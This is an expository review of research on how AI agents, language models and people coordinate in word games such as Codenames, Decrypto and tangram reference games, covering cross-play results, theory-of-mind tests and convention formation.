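| **Combined** | 11.18 (21%) | 5.86 (1%) | 5.53 (0%) |

Pairs of agents with the same word vectors never lost a game. Word2Vec and GloVe lost nearly a quarter of their games together, and averaged more than eight turns even when they won. The Combined agent, which contains both sets of vectors, played almost as well with GloVe as with its own copy but badly with Word2Vec, probably because the GloVe values dominate its similarity scores.

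#### How small a difference is enough?

Archibald and Brosnahan (2024), in *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game*, compared seven word-vector agents that used the same strategy with different embeddings. They had each pairing play 1,500 sets of 50 games and rated the teams on a scale like the one used in chess, where a team rated d above another should beat it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

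Four of the agents used GloVe, with vectors of 50, 100, 200 or 300 numbers. Even these similar agents could work poorly together. The 50-number clue-giver was rated 2.05 with a matching guesser and 0.26 with the 300-number guesser. By the rating formula, the matching team should win about 86% of games against the mixed one. The 200-number and 300-number versions did better together than the 50-number and 300-number pair, with ratings of 1.51 and 1.26 depending on which gave the clues.

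An agent based on ConceptNet Numberbatch, an embedding that also draws on a database of relations between words, had the highest rating with its own copy, 2.12. As a clue-giver, it had a negative rating with every other guesser and won only 59% to 77% of those games, the worst record of the seven. We could not have predicted this from its self-play score, because the six agents that played with an exact match were all rated between 2.05 and 2.12.

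Archibald and Brosnahan compare the problem to a simple coordination game, much like the lever game. On this view, no clue is inherently better than another, and a clue works if the partners connect the words in the same way. This describes these agents exactly, but it is a little too strong for people, who would find some clues hopeless from any partner.

### Are language models better with unfamiliar teammates?

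Stephenson and colleagues also paired four language models from 2024 in every combination, again for 100 games each.

| Clue-giver | GPT-4o guesses | Gemini 1.5 guesses | Claude 3.5 Sonnet guesses | Llama 3.1-70B guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 10.58 (16%) | 9.81 (10%) | 10.50 (15%) | 11.17 (17%) |
| **Gemini 1.5** | 10.95 (17%) | 10.38 (14%) | 11.18 (19%) | 11.28 (17%) |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 12.34 (30%) | 10.55 (18%) | 11.01 (22%) | 11.31 (21%) |
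| **Llama 3.1-70B** | 10.56 (12%) | 10.54 (11%) | 10.79 (13%) | 10.18 (8%) |

The four self-play scores average 10.5 and the twelve cross-play scores average 10.9, a difference that chance could easily produce because scores vary so much from game to game. Changing partners therefore worsened the language models' scores very little, whereas it roughly doubled those of Word2Vec and GloVe. Gemini 1.5 was the best guesser for GPT-4o's clues, ahead of GPT-4o itself.

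This is probably partly good news for cooperation with strangers, since language models learn from largely overlapping text and a clue such as "Hogwarts" depends on knowledge that millions of people share. But the language models' win rates also had less room to fall, because their matching pairs already lost between 8% and 22% of games, while the matching word-vector pairs lost none.

Some of those losses happened because the clue-giver failed to check its clue against the rest of the board, not because the associations were unfamiliar. In one game, GPT-4o gave the clue "Picnic, 2" when its team's remaining words were "plate", "trunk" and "beach". The guesser found "plate" but then wrongly chose "jam", as many people would have. A guesser with the same associations as the clue-giver would also have linked "jam" with picnics. In another game, Llama gave "Spark, 2" when the assassin was "bolt".

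How much risk the clue-giver took also mattered more than the match between partners. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to link about two words with each clue, and its teams lost 18% to 30% of their games. Llama 3.1-70B averaged about 1.3 words, and its teams lost 8% to 13%. Across all language-model pairings, the rank correlation between the number in the clue and the share of games lost was 0.82. The pairing that lost most often in either table was Claude 3.5 Sonnet giving clues to GPT-4o. Claude took the most risk of the four clue-givers, and GPT-4o almost never stopped guessing before it reached the number in the clue. With the same clue-giver, Gemini 1.5 stopped early on 18% of turns and lost far fewer games.

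Because of cost and usage limits, Stephenson and colleagues paired the newer reasoning models only with copies of themselves. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best score among the language models, 8.41, but we don't know whether its clues would have worked as well with another guesser. *Ad-hoc Concept Forming in the Game Codenames* (2025) has the same limitation, because one language model plays both clue-giver and guesser against a mock opponent.

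They also never put a language model and a word-vector agent on the same team, because the word-vector agents produced errors when they met clues outside their vocabulary, such as "Hogwarts". Lupu and colleagues did mix the two in Decrypto, and those teams had many more miscommunications than teams of only language models. So language models may cope well with each other's associations but still struggle with a partner whose associations come from a different source, which could be the more relevant case for human partners.

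### When people join the game

People often can't make sense of clues that word-vector agents decode easily. Stephenson and colleagues cite "Perry, 2", which a word-vector agent gave for "Mexico" and "berry", and "Deer, 3", which Word2Vec gave for "buck", "bear" and "robin". They suggest that people expect a reason for the connection, such as a common category, while an embedding provides only a degree of similarity. A person might have given "animal" for "buck" and "bear".

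A language model can offer humanlike clues, and there are signs that people like them. Stephenson and colleagues cite a 2020 test in which participants preferred an agent built on GPT-2, an early language model, to other agents. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Cooperative Games*, Sidji, Smith and Rogerson (2024) had people play Codenames with a language-model assistant. They argue that such games have been hard for AI because people rely on social dynamics and sophisticated thinking, and that generative AI may change this.

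Preferences are a poor measure of a shared code. In a bachelor's thesis, van Schelven (2026) had participants play an edited version of Codenames with three language-model assistants. The assistants' instructions called for similar hints but optimistic, neutral or pessimistic commentary. Participants consistently ranked the neutral assistant as the most useful. If the hints were similar, the tone of the commentary must have influenced how useful the assistants seemed. To find out whether people understand a model's clues, we need to count the words they guess correctly.

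*Strategy and structure in Codenames* compares how people and GPT-4 play, and finds evidence that both rely on the same basic strategy of judging how closely pairs of words are related. The word-vector agents do much the same thing with cosine similarities. They show that a common strategy isn't enough, because two players can both look for the most closely related words and still disagree about which ones those are.

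### People don't all share one code

A British speaker may call the storage space at the back of a car the "boot", while an American who hears the word is likely to think of footwear. *Communicate to Play* (White, Pandey and Pan, 2024) uses this example to show that a clue can fail between two competent speakers of the same language.

Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues (2023) collected a large set of human games to study such failures in *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet*. Codenames Duet is a cooperative version of Codenames in which two players take turns giving clues. Each player sees a different map of the same 25 words, which marks nine as goal words, three as words to avoid and 13 as neutral. The pair must find all the goal words, and they lose if they pick a word to avoid.

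The researchers recruited 153 players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and recorded 794 games in English. The players also answered questions about their background, personality, politics and moral values. In one game, the clue-giver used "slip" to point to "fall" and "drop", but the guesser thought of a slip of paper and chose "receipt" and "check".

The pairs, in which both players were human, won only 199 of the 794 games, or 25%. This is partly because Shaikh and colleagues chose 100 abstract words with several meanings to provoke varied answers.

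Shaikh and colleagues tested whether players' backgrounds mattered by training small language models to predict their moves with and without information about them. The model T5 was scored from 0 to 100 on how much its predictions overlapped with the players' real choices. Its score for guesses rose from 64.96 to 67.25 when given each player's age, country and native language, and its score for clues rose from 23.86 to 26.54 when given their political and moral values. Another model, RoBERTa, predicted whether a guess would be right, and its score improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on a scale of 0 to 1 when given the players' personality scores.

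Shaikh and colleagues conclude that background plays a "vital role", which is more than these numbers support. Each number is the best result from five sets of background information, and some sets made predictions worse. A third model, BART, fell from 23.00 to 20.64 at predicting clues when given age, country and native language. The individual clues are more persuasive than the averages. Background information changed the predicted clue for "match" from "game" to "cricket", and for "undertaker" from "funeral" to "wrestler". Such clues work very well with a partner who follows cricket or wrestling but badly with one who doesn't, much like GloVe's "oil".

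White and colleagues used the same games to build separate embeddings for different groups. They adjusted GloVe so that each clue moved closer to the words that human guessers had chosen and further from the others on the board. They tested the embeddings on players whose games they hadn't used in training. For people with a master's degree or doctorate, an embedding adjusted to that group predicted guesses 9% better than one adjusted to everyone else. Splitting the players by country or politics produced similarly large differences.

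These results are about predicting moves, so they don't show how many games a pair loses because its members come from different backgrounds. But they suggest that "human conventions" vary between groups, rather than forming one set that a model either has or lacks. Most of these players were white, most were between 30 and 45, and 57% described themselves as liberal. Both the players and a model that learned their associations perfectly might still confuse a teenager in Lagos.

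## What must each player infer about the others, and where do models go wrong?

Two players can connect words in the same way and still misunderstand each other. The clue "fusion" fits both "star", because nuclear fusion powers stars, and "jazz", because jazz fusion is a style of music. A decoder who knows both facts still has to work out which one the encoder had in mind. In Decrypto, the answer depends partly on what the encoder expected the interceptor to guess.

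Lupu and colleagues describe this reasoning with the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of communication that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. They also built three tests into the game to find out whether language models can reason about what another player knows.

### Literal and pragmatic listeners

The framework starts with a literal listener, who interprets a message using only the meaning of its words. Suppose two people are at a table, one wearing glasses and the other wearing glasses and a hat. A speaker who may use only one word says "glasses". The word fits both people, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 1/2 of being the person the speaker means.

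A pragmatic listener also asks why the speaker chose "glasses". For the person with the hat, "hat" would have been clearer. If the speaker picks words in proportion to how well a literal listener would understand them, the speaker will call that person "hat" two thirds of the time and "glasses" one third of the time. The speaker can only call the other person "glasses". "Glasses" is therefore three times as likely if the speaker means the person without a hat, so the pragmatic listener gives that person a probability of 3/4.

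In Decrypto, the encoder also wants to avoid words that would help the interceptor, so the decoder has to take that into account too.

### The decoder's rule

The derivation treats each turn separately and uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| u | The three hints |
| m | A code that the hints might stand for |
| P_Lit | The probability that a literal listener gives to m after seeing u |
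| P_Eve | The probability that the interceptor guesses m after seeing u |
| β | How much a miscommunication would matter on this turn, from 0 to 1 |
| ε | How much an intercept would matter on this turn, from 0 to 1 |
| λ | How reliably the encoder picks the best hints (at 0, it picks at random) |

The literal listener is given the keywords and assigns equal probability to every unused code that fits the hints and zero to the rest. With the keywords "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane", the hints "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot" fit both 1-3-4 and 2-3-4. If no other code fits, each gets 1/2.

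The encoder gives each possible set of hints a score, called its utility:

U = β log P_Lit + ε log(1 − P_Eve)

Both logarithms are zero at best. The first falls as the hints become harder to understand, and the second falls as an intercept becomes more likely. The encoder then chooses hints u for code m with probability

e^(λU) / Z(m)

Z(m) is the sum of e^(λU) over all the hints the encoder could have given for that code. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

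The decoder works backwards by Bayes' rule, which weights each code by how likely the encoder would have been to give these hints for it. All unused codes are equally likely beforehand, so that factor cancels. Since e^(λβ log P_Lit) is the same as P_Lit^(λβ), Lupu and colleagues arrive at this rule:

belief in m ∝ P_Lit^(λβ) × (1 − P_Eve)^(λε)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The decoder calculates the right-hand side for each code and divides by the total.

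The published derivation has two flaws. The smaller one is a sign error. The paper defines utility as log P_Lit minus a cost of ε log(1 − P_Eve). That logarithm is negative, so subtracting it would reward the encoder for hints that the interceptor understands. The argument clearly needs the plus sign shown above, which appears in the paper's next equation, so the cost should have been −ε log(1 − P_Eve).

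The other flaw is that the rule leaves out Z(m), which differs from code to code and so doesn't cancel. Without it, the listener in the glasses example would have no reason to favor either person, because the literal probability of "glasses" is 1/2 for both. The published rule lets the decoder reason that a hint would have been too risky for one of the codes, but not that one of the codes had better hints available. It is still a good approximation when every code has about equally good hints, and Z(m) does appear later in the same appendix, in the calculation of the encoder's expected utility.

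### What happens when the decoder misjudges the encoder?

Suppose the earlier hints for number 1 were about astronomy. An interceptor who sees "fusion" will probably connect it with astronomy, and will guess 1-3-4 with probability 0.8 and 2-3-4 with probability 0.2. The hints fit both codes equally well, and β, ε and λ are all 1.

The weight for 1-3-4 is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, and the weight for 2-3-4 is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8. The decoder should therefore choose "jazz", since an encoder who meant "star" would have avoided such an obvious hint.

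This works only if the encoder expected the interceptor to think of "star". The table shows how the decoder's beliefs change with its assumptions.

| What the decoder assumes | Belief in "star" | Belief in "jazz" |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder expects guesses of 0.8 "star", 0.2 "jazz" | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The encoder expects guesses of 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The encoder expects guesses of 0.2 "star", 0.8 "jazz" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
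| As in the first row, but an intercept matters half as much (ε = 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| As in the first row, but an intercept doesn't matter (ε = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As in the first row, but the encoder chooses more reliably (λ = 2) | 0.06 | 0.94 |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

Every row has the same interceptor and hints. The first three rows differ only in what the decoder thinks the encoder thinks about the interceptor. Lupu and colleagues call this second-order theory of mind and point out that good decoding requires it whenever ε is above zero.

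A decoder can also go wrong by assuming the encoder is more careful than it is. Suppose the encoder forgot about the interceptor and wrote "fusion" for "star" because it was the first word that came to mind. A decoder that assumes a careful encoder will choose "jazz" with 80% confidence and be wrong. Language models tend to give obvious hints in Decrypto, so a person who decodes for one should probably take its hints fairly literally.

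Putting Z(m) back can change the answer as well. Suppose there are many safe and clear hints for "jazz" but few for "star", so that Z is four times as large for 2-3-4. The weights become 0.1 and 0.4/4 = 0.1, and the decoder can't choose between the two. The weight for 2-3-4 falls because an encoder who meant "jazz" could easily have found a better hint than "fusion".

A decoder rarely knows what kind of encoder it has, so an extension of the framework lets it average over several kinds. Suppose a careful encoder would give these hints 1% of the time for "star" and 4% of the time for "jazz", while a careless one would give them 3% of the time for either. A decoder who thinks both kinds equally likely gets averages of 2% and 3.5%, which make "jazz" 64% likely, instead of the 80% it would be if the encoder were known to be careful. Lupu and colleagues suggest using this extension to study players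 from different cultures, because a decoder will often guess wrong when the encoder is of a kind it considers unlikely.

### How well must the encoder know the interceptor?

The encoder's problem is simpler, because it only needs to predict how the interceptor will read the hints. Lupu and colleagues consider the case where the decoder is sure to understand, so only the risk of interception matters. They conclude that the encoder does best only if its model of the interceptor is exactly right.

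That claim is slightly too strong, even by their own formulas. Suppose an encoder must choose between two sets of hints, which the interceptor would guess correctly with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5. With λ = 1, an encoder who knows these probabilities picks the safer set 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 62% of the time, and the average risk of an intercept is 32%. An encoder who wrongly puts the second risk at 0.9 picks the safer set 89% of the time, and the average risk falls to 23%. Exaggerating a real danger helps an encoder whose choices are a little random. The encoder mainly needs to rank the hints correctly, and it loses most when it mistakes a dangerous hint for a safe one.

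All of this describes ideal play. It doesn't show that people calculate probabilities when they play Decrypto, or that a model needs to. It also assumes that the encoder and decoder agree on which hints fit which keywords, but players with different vocabularies often disagree.

### Three tests inside the game

Lupu and colleagues adapted their tests from two well-known experiments with children. In the first, by Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington, a child sees a box of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and finds pencils inside. The experimenter then asks what the child had thought was in the box, and what another child would think. Young children often answer "pencils" to both questions.

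In the Decrypto version, the hint history plays the part of the closed box and the keywords play the part of the pencils. On every turn except the first, the researchers give the model that plays the interceptor three separate prompts:

- Prompt A asks the model to predict the four keywords.
- Prompt B reveals the keywords and asks what the model thought they were before the reveal.
- Prompt C reveals the keywords and asks what a "second interceptor" would think they were before the reveal.

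The researchers count only turns on which the answer to A is wrong, since otherwise there is no false belief to report. Comparing A with B measures representational change, the ability to recognise that one's own belief has changed, while comparing A with C measures false belief, the ability to recognise that someone else can be wrong about the world.

Each comparison has a weak and a strong form. A model passes the weak form if its answer to B or C differs from the real keywords. It passes the strong form only if that answer matches its answer to A. For example, suppose the keyword "star" has the hints "sun" and "fame", and the model's answer to A included "light". If it later answers "celebrity", it avoids the child's mistake but doesn't reproduce its own guess.

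The third test measures perspective taking. It comes from Jean Piaget's three mountains problem, in which a child works out how a model landscape looks from another position. In Decrypto, the researchers ask the encoder to predict the interceptor's guess right after it gives its hints. They record how often the prediction is correct and how often the encoder predicts that the interceptor will get the code right.

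### What the models did

Most models did well on the weak forms, and Llama 3.1-70B did slightly better than newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and OpenAI's o1 with high reasoning effort. No model passed the strong forms more than 10% of the time.

In the perspective-taking test, every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted an intercept on nearly every turn, including the first, when the interceptor can only guess. The interceptor succeeded on about 52% of turns.

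In one first turn, the keywords were "hill", "library", "material" and "marriage", and the code was 1-4-3. Llama 3.1-70B gave the hints "slope", "wedding" and "fabric". After some muddled reasoning, it concluded that an interceptor without the keywords would be guessing at random, and it predicted 2-3-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave nearly the same hints, but it listed the four keywords among what the interceptor knew and concluded that the interceptor would guess 1-4-3.

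OpenAI's o1 made the same mistake, so the researchers added a reminder that the interceptor did not know the keywords or even the set they came from. o1 then reasonably wrote that the hints might suggest a hill, a marriage and a material. But it also supposed that the interceptor could turn those ideas into 1-4-3 through "some consistent numbering system", even though nothing public connects a hill with the number 1 on the first turn.

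Lupu and colleagues see a second failure here. If the encoder thought the interceptor would guess the code, it should have chosen other hints. They suggest the cause may be training on problems with checkable answers, which rewards a model for always giving a definite answer, but they haven't tested this.

### Do the tests measure what they seem to?

Two of the scores are hard to interpret because the strong forms require a model to reproduce an answer that it gave in a separate exchange. The child in the Smarties experiment can remember expecting sweets, and almost anyone would expect the same. But a model that receives prompt B has no record of its answer to prompt A, and a few hints usually allow many reasonable guesses. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's choice of words, doesn't solve this, because the prompts are worded differently.

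The model also has to name four words. If all four must match, as the pass rule implies, a model that independently reproduced each word 56% of the time would pass only about 10% of the time (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10). A model with a low score could therefore still be fairly consistent.

Perfect consistency may be the wrong standard for false belief. Two sensible people who see the same hints will often guess different keywords, so a model may be reasoning well when it predicts that the second interceptor's guess will differ from its own. The weak form, by contrast, is too lenient, because any wrong answer passes, including four random words.

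Researchers could add a simple control to the test of representational change by giving a model prompt A in two different wordings and checking how often it produces the same four keywords. If it rarely does, its failure to recover them after the reveal is weak evidence about its understanding of beliefs.

The perspective-taking score has a different weakness, which is that the encoder must predict a single code as the interceptor's guess instead of estimating how likely an intercept is. Suppose the interceptor has a 30% chance of guessing correctly and spreads its other guesses over many wrong codes. The correct code is still the most likely guess, so the encoder should name it, even though it expects the interceptor to fail. An encoder that did this on every turn would always predict an intercept and be right about 52% of the time. This may explain why Llama 3.1-70B, the only model that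 didn't constantly predict intercepts, was also less accurate than the others at predicting the interceptor's guesses.

On the first turn, an interceptor who guesses at random is equally likely to pick any of the 24 codes, so predicting the true one is no worse than predicting any other. The models' written reasoning is therefore better evidence of a mistake than the score. Claude stated that the interceptor knew the keywords, which is false under any reading of the question. But Lupu and colleagues print only a few such answers, so we can't tell how much of the score comes from this error.

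The lay summary of the conference version compares the models' failures to those of children under five. The comparison fits the perspective-taking examples, where the models attributed their own knowledge to someone else, but it fits the Smarties test poorly, because a child who answers "pencils" would fail the weak form, which most models pass. Lupu and colleagues report no human scores on their versions of the tests, so we don't know how adults would do.

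The results also don't show that these scores predict success with human partners. Llama 3.1-70B led the tests, but when decoding human hints, its error rate per turn was about twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed at perspective taking. Theory of mind may still be useful for cooperation, because the tests and the human games involved different roles. The tests used models as interceptors or encoders, while the human games used them as decoders, who know the keywords and can often succeed through word associations alone.

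### What does passing a theory-of-mind test prove?

The same doubts apply to theory-of-mind tests for language models more generally. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because some take theory of mind to mean giving the same answers as people, while others take it to mean reaching those answers by the same kind of computation. Most positive results concern the answers, while most negative ones come from changing the questions to expose a difference in the computation, so both can be right.

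The problem has been compared to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. An animal that touches its own forehead seems to recognise itself. But an engineer could build a robot that raises its arm whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising anything.

A model can also pass for the wrong reasons. In one example, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. Companies can also train new versions of a model on the questions that earlier versions got wrong, which raises the scores without changing the model's method.

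In 2023, Tomer Ullman argued that passing a much-discussed test doesn't show that a model has theory of mind. In the test, Sam finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. But when the bag was made of transparent plastic, so that Sam could see the popcorn, models that had passed the original version still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

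The three now treat it more cautiously. A model may fail because it doesn't connect "transparent" with what Sam can see, even if it can reason about what Sam believes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes many of these errors to models' limited grasp of the physical world, since a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. People also do worse on the altered versions, though not nearly as badly as the models.

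Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend that researchers state what else a test demands, add control conditions for those demands, and measure how people do. Decrypto avoids some of the older problems because it involves no physical scenes and memorised answers would be of little use. But its tests lack the recommended human scores, and the strong forms make the kind of extra demand that Hu, Sosa and Ullman warn about.

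### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) object in *Position* that most tests measure what they call literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do. A partner also needs functional theory of mind, the ability to choose good actions in response. We assume that a person who can predict a partner will use the prediction, but they argue that we can't assume this of a language model.

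In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best reply is paper, which scores 1 point per round, while choosing at random averages 0.

The researchers measured how often each model correctly predicted the opponent's next move and how many points it lost per round compared with the best play. They also calculated how many points it would have lost by playing the best reply to its own predictions. The table includes a simple program that counts what has happened so far.

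| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| R1-Distill | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but scored about as badly as a random player. Telling a model the opponent's next move didn't fully solve the problem. Llama 3 70B still lost 0.238 points per round with this help, and 0.153 when the prompt also stressed maximising its score.

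By contrast, R1-Distill, which Lupu and colleagues also tested in Decrypto, played slightly better than the counting program but predicted much worse than the other models. When the opponent's moves depended on the model's own, R1-Distill lost 0.906 points per round and predicted correctly only 39% of the time, so its good play against a predictable opponent did not extend to one that reacted.

In the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one, R1-Distill did better than the counting program with both kinds of partner. With a reactive partner, it lost 0.045 points per round, compared with 0.468 for the program. These losses can't be compared with those in rock, paper, scissors because the two games' payoffs are on different scales.

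These experiments are simple enough to separate prediction from action, but the models are old, and beating an opponent that always plays rock doesn't require a language model. The counting program also does well without any notion of a mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they care whether an agent adapts, not how. Hu, Sosa and Ullman would want to know how. Adaptation is the more useful measure for judging a teammate in a particular game, but the method also matters for predicting how the teammate will do in a new one, because a shortcut that works in one game may fail in the next.

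The distinction also helps to explain the Decrypto result. The encoder gave its hints before the researchers asked it to predict whether they would be intercepted, so it had no chance to change them when it predicted an intercept. The unchanged hints therefore don't show that it fails to act on its predictions. A fairer test would let the encoder revise its hints after making the prediction. If it kept the old hints, or chose new ones that were just as easy to intercept, the problem would be how it uses the prediction.

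### Models of 2026

Published scores on Decrypto's three tests still seem to cover only models from 2024 and early 2025. Studies of newer models use other tests, and their results are mixed.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study by Trott and colleagues of 41 openly available models from five families. Larger models were more sensitive to what a story character could be expected to know. This is evidence against the idea that models generally lose the ability to track what others know as they improve. However, the study compared models by size, while the Decrypto comparison was between older models and newer ones trained to reason.

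The ranking of models also depends on the test. Lupu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1-70B led all three of Decrypto's tests, but on another test, described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it and GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance. The survey treats the gap between what models can predict and what they do as a deeper problem than memorised test answers.

Gemini 3 Pro's play in the light-switch game is a recent sign of that gap, because it relied on a code it had just recognised as arbitrary. *DialToM* (2026) tests the distinction in conversations, with one set of tasks about what has already happened and another about what will follow from it.

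Researchers can also ask models for their beliefs during a game. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi Agent Systems*, a 2026 thesis, does this at fixed points during discussions in a version of *Among Us*, where most players try to identify hidden impostors. It covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. The models' beliefs were well calibrated, so when they gave something a 70% chance, it was true about 70% of the time. Ratings based on wins reflected how well models detected impostors, but did not reflect at all how well they deceived others as impostors.

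The same method would suit the perspective-taking test in Decrypto. If the encoder had to give the probability of an intercept instead of a single code, its answer would show how uncertain it was. On the first turn, the right answer would be about 4%.

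## Can a person and a model build a shared vocabulary by playing repeatedly?

In Decrypto and Codenames, partners rely mostly on associations they already have. In a repeated reference game, they have time to create new ones, because the director, who describes the items, and the matcher, who picks them out, go through the same set several times.

### The tangram game

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran the classic version of this experiment with pairs of people. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat on opposite sides of a screen, each student with the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a figure made from seven simple shapes, with no obvious name. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the cards in a certain order, and they could talk as much as they liked. Each pair played six times, with a new order each time,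 and the matchers misplaced only 2% of the cards.

One director began by describing a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second game this became "the person ice skating that has two arms", and by the fourth it was "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first game and 8 in the sixth. They also went from speaking 3.7 times per figure to about once.

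Matchers contributed a lot to the shared vocabulary. In the first game they asked for more detail on 36% of placements, and on 37% they suggested a detail and asked the director to confirm it. By the sixth game both figures were 3% or less. Sometimes a matcher proposed a different name. When one director described a person carrying something that stuck out to the left, the matcher asked if it was the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed, and used the matcher's phrase in the next game.

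Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this with a principle of least collaborative effort, under which partners try to minimise the work they do together, not just the number of words the speaker uses. A director who is unsure can offer a rough description and let the matcher ask questions, which may take less effort than composing a perfect description. Once both have accepted a description, they can refer back to it with a word or two.

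The change in directors' word counts suggests that the names had become fixed. In the first game, directors used about 4.6 fewer words for each successive card, since fewer cards remained to cause confusion. In the sixth game, the decrease was only 0.4 words per card. If directors had been saying just enough to rule out the remaining cards, the decrease would have been the same in every game.

Pairs also came to prefer analogies, such as "ice skater", to geometric descriptions, such as a diamond on top of a square. They used both for 42% of the figures in the first game, but by the sixth, 77% of references used an analogy alone. An analogy describes the whole figure at once, but it works only if both partners see the likeness. When one pair had failed to agree on what a figure looked like, the director called it "your monk and my machine-gun".

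### Conceptual pacts

Psychologists call the repeated use of the same terms within a conversation lexical entrainment. *When conceptual pacts are broken* gives two possible explanations. People may keep using a word out of habit because they have linked it to an object, or they may have formed a conceptual pact, a temporary, flexible agreement to view the object in a particular way. Unlike a habit, which should carry over to any partner, a pact applies only to the people who made it.

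A conceptual pact is a convention in the loose sense that another name would have worked as well. For example, different directors called the same tangram an ice skater and a ballerina. Some researchers reserve the word "convention" for meanings that a whole community shares, so disagreements about whether models form conventions may partly be about how the word is defined.

### People and GPT-5 with ten figures

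Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, tested people and OpenAI's GPT-5 on an online version of the game. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten tangrams, in five blocks that each used every figure once. The players took turns as director. The director typed a description of a marked figure, the matcher chose one of the ten, and both then saw the right answer and the matcher's choice. The matcher couldn't reply or ask questions.

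The researchers randomly assigned students to a human partner or to GPT-5, without saying which, and kept data from 109 of them. They gave GPT-5 the same instructions as the students and set it to low reasoning effort, which limits how much it reasons before answering. They also had copies of GPT-5 play each other.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Lexical overlap with the previous block |
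|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, about twice the human figure by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 by the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

In the first block, GPT-5 did about as badly with a copy of itself as with a person. The difference was 2 points, and it grew to nearly 30 by the last block. So the mixed pairs did worse mainly because they learned much less from playing together.

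The AI pairs may have learned in a way that people can't. After each round, both copies of the model have a record of which figure the description belonged to. If the next director repeats that description almost word for word, the matcher can find it in the transcript and choose the same figure without working out why the description fits. Jones and colleagues point out that a model of this type can potentially recall earlier descriptions without error. A person is unlikely to repeat a 56-word description, so this method would be of little use in a human-AI pair.

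The overlap scores understate how stable the human pairs' names were, because shortening a description, as human pairs are known to do, lowers the score. Jones and colleagues divide the number of different words that two descriptions share by the number of different words in the two combined. If "leaping dancer with a diamond head" becomes "leaping dancer", the score is only 2/6 = 0.33, even though no word is new. Repeating a long description exactly scores 1. The measure also limits the score of a mixed pair whose members write at very different lengths. A 6-word description can share at most 6 words with a 56-word one, for a maximum score of about 0.11.

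#### What went wrong in the mixed pairs?

People and GPT-5 described the figures differently. Jones and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to classify the descriptions. In human pairs, 68% were analogies, 12% were geometric and 13% combined the two. In AI pairs, only 5% were analogies, while 38% were geometric and 57% combined the two. Mixed pairs fell in between, with 24% analogies, 23% geometric and 52% combining the two.

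The researchers also checked whether players kept descriptions that had worked, by comparing each description with the previous one for the same figure. The two were more alike after a success than after a failure when a person wrote for a person, when a person wrote for GPT-5, and when GPT-5 wrote for another copy of itself. When GPT-5 wrote for a person, the difference was not significant (p = 0.307).

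This analysis was exploratory and could have missed a small effect. But its result fits the sample games, in which people offered short names and GPT-5 often didn't adopt them. Because the roles alternated, the person may well have written the description that worked last time.

People also contributed to the problem by writing longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. They may have been trying to help, but longer messages give a pair less chance to settle on a short name. When paired with GPT-5, 83% of people thought their partner was an AI system, compared with 12% when paired with another person.

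### The "Humanlike" prompt

If GPT-5's style was the problem, a different prompt might solve it. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote a "Humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short, and make them shorter as the game went on. They had copies of GPT-5 play each other and adjusted the prompt until the descriptions resembled human ones. For example, GPT-5 might first describe a figure as a "leaping dancer" and list details about the head, arm and leg, then end up calling it just "leaping dancer".

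Of the 142 people who took part this time, 39 played with the original GPT-5, 39 with the "Humanlike" version, and 64 in human pairs. The "Humanlike" prompt shortened descriptions in the mixed pairs to about the length of those in human pairs. Accuracy improved a little compared with the original prompt (p = 0.04), but overlap did not improve significantly, and both remained clearly below the level of human pairs.

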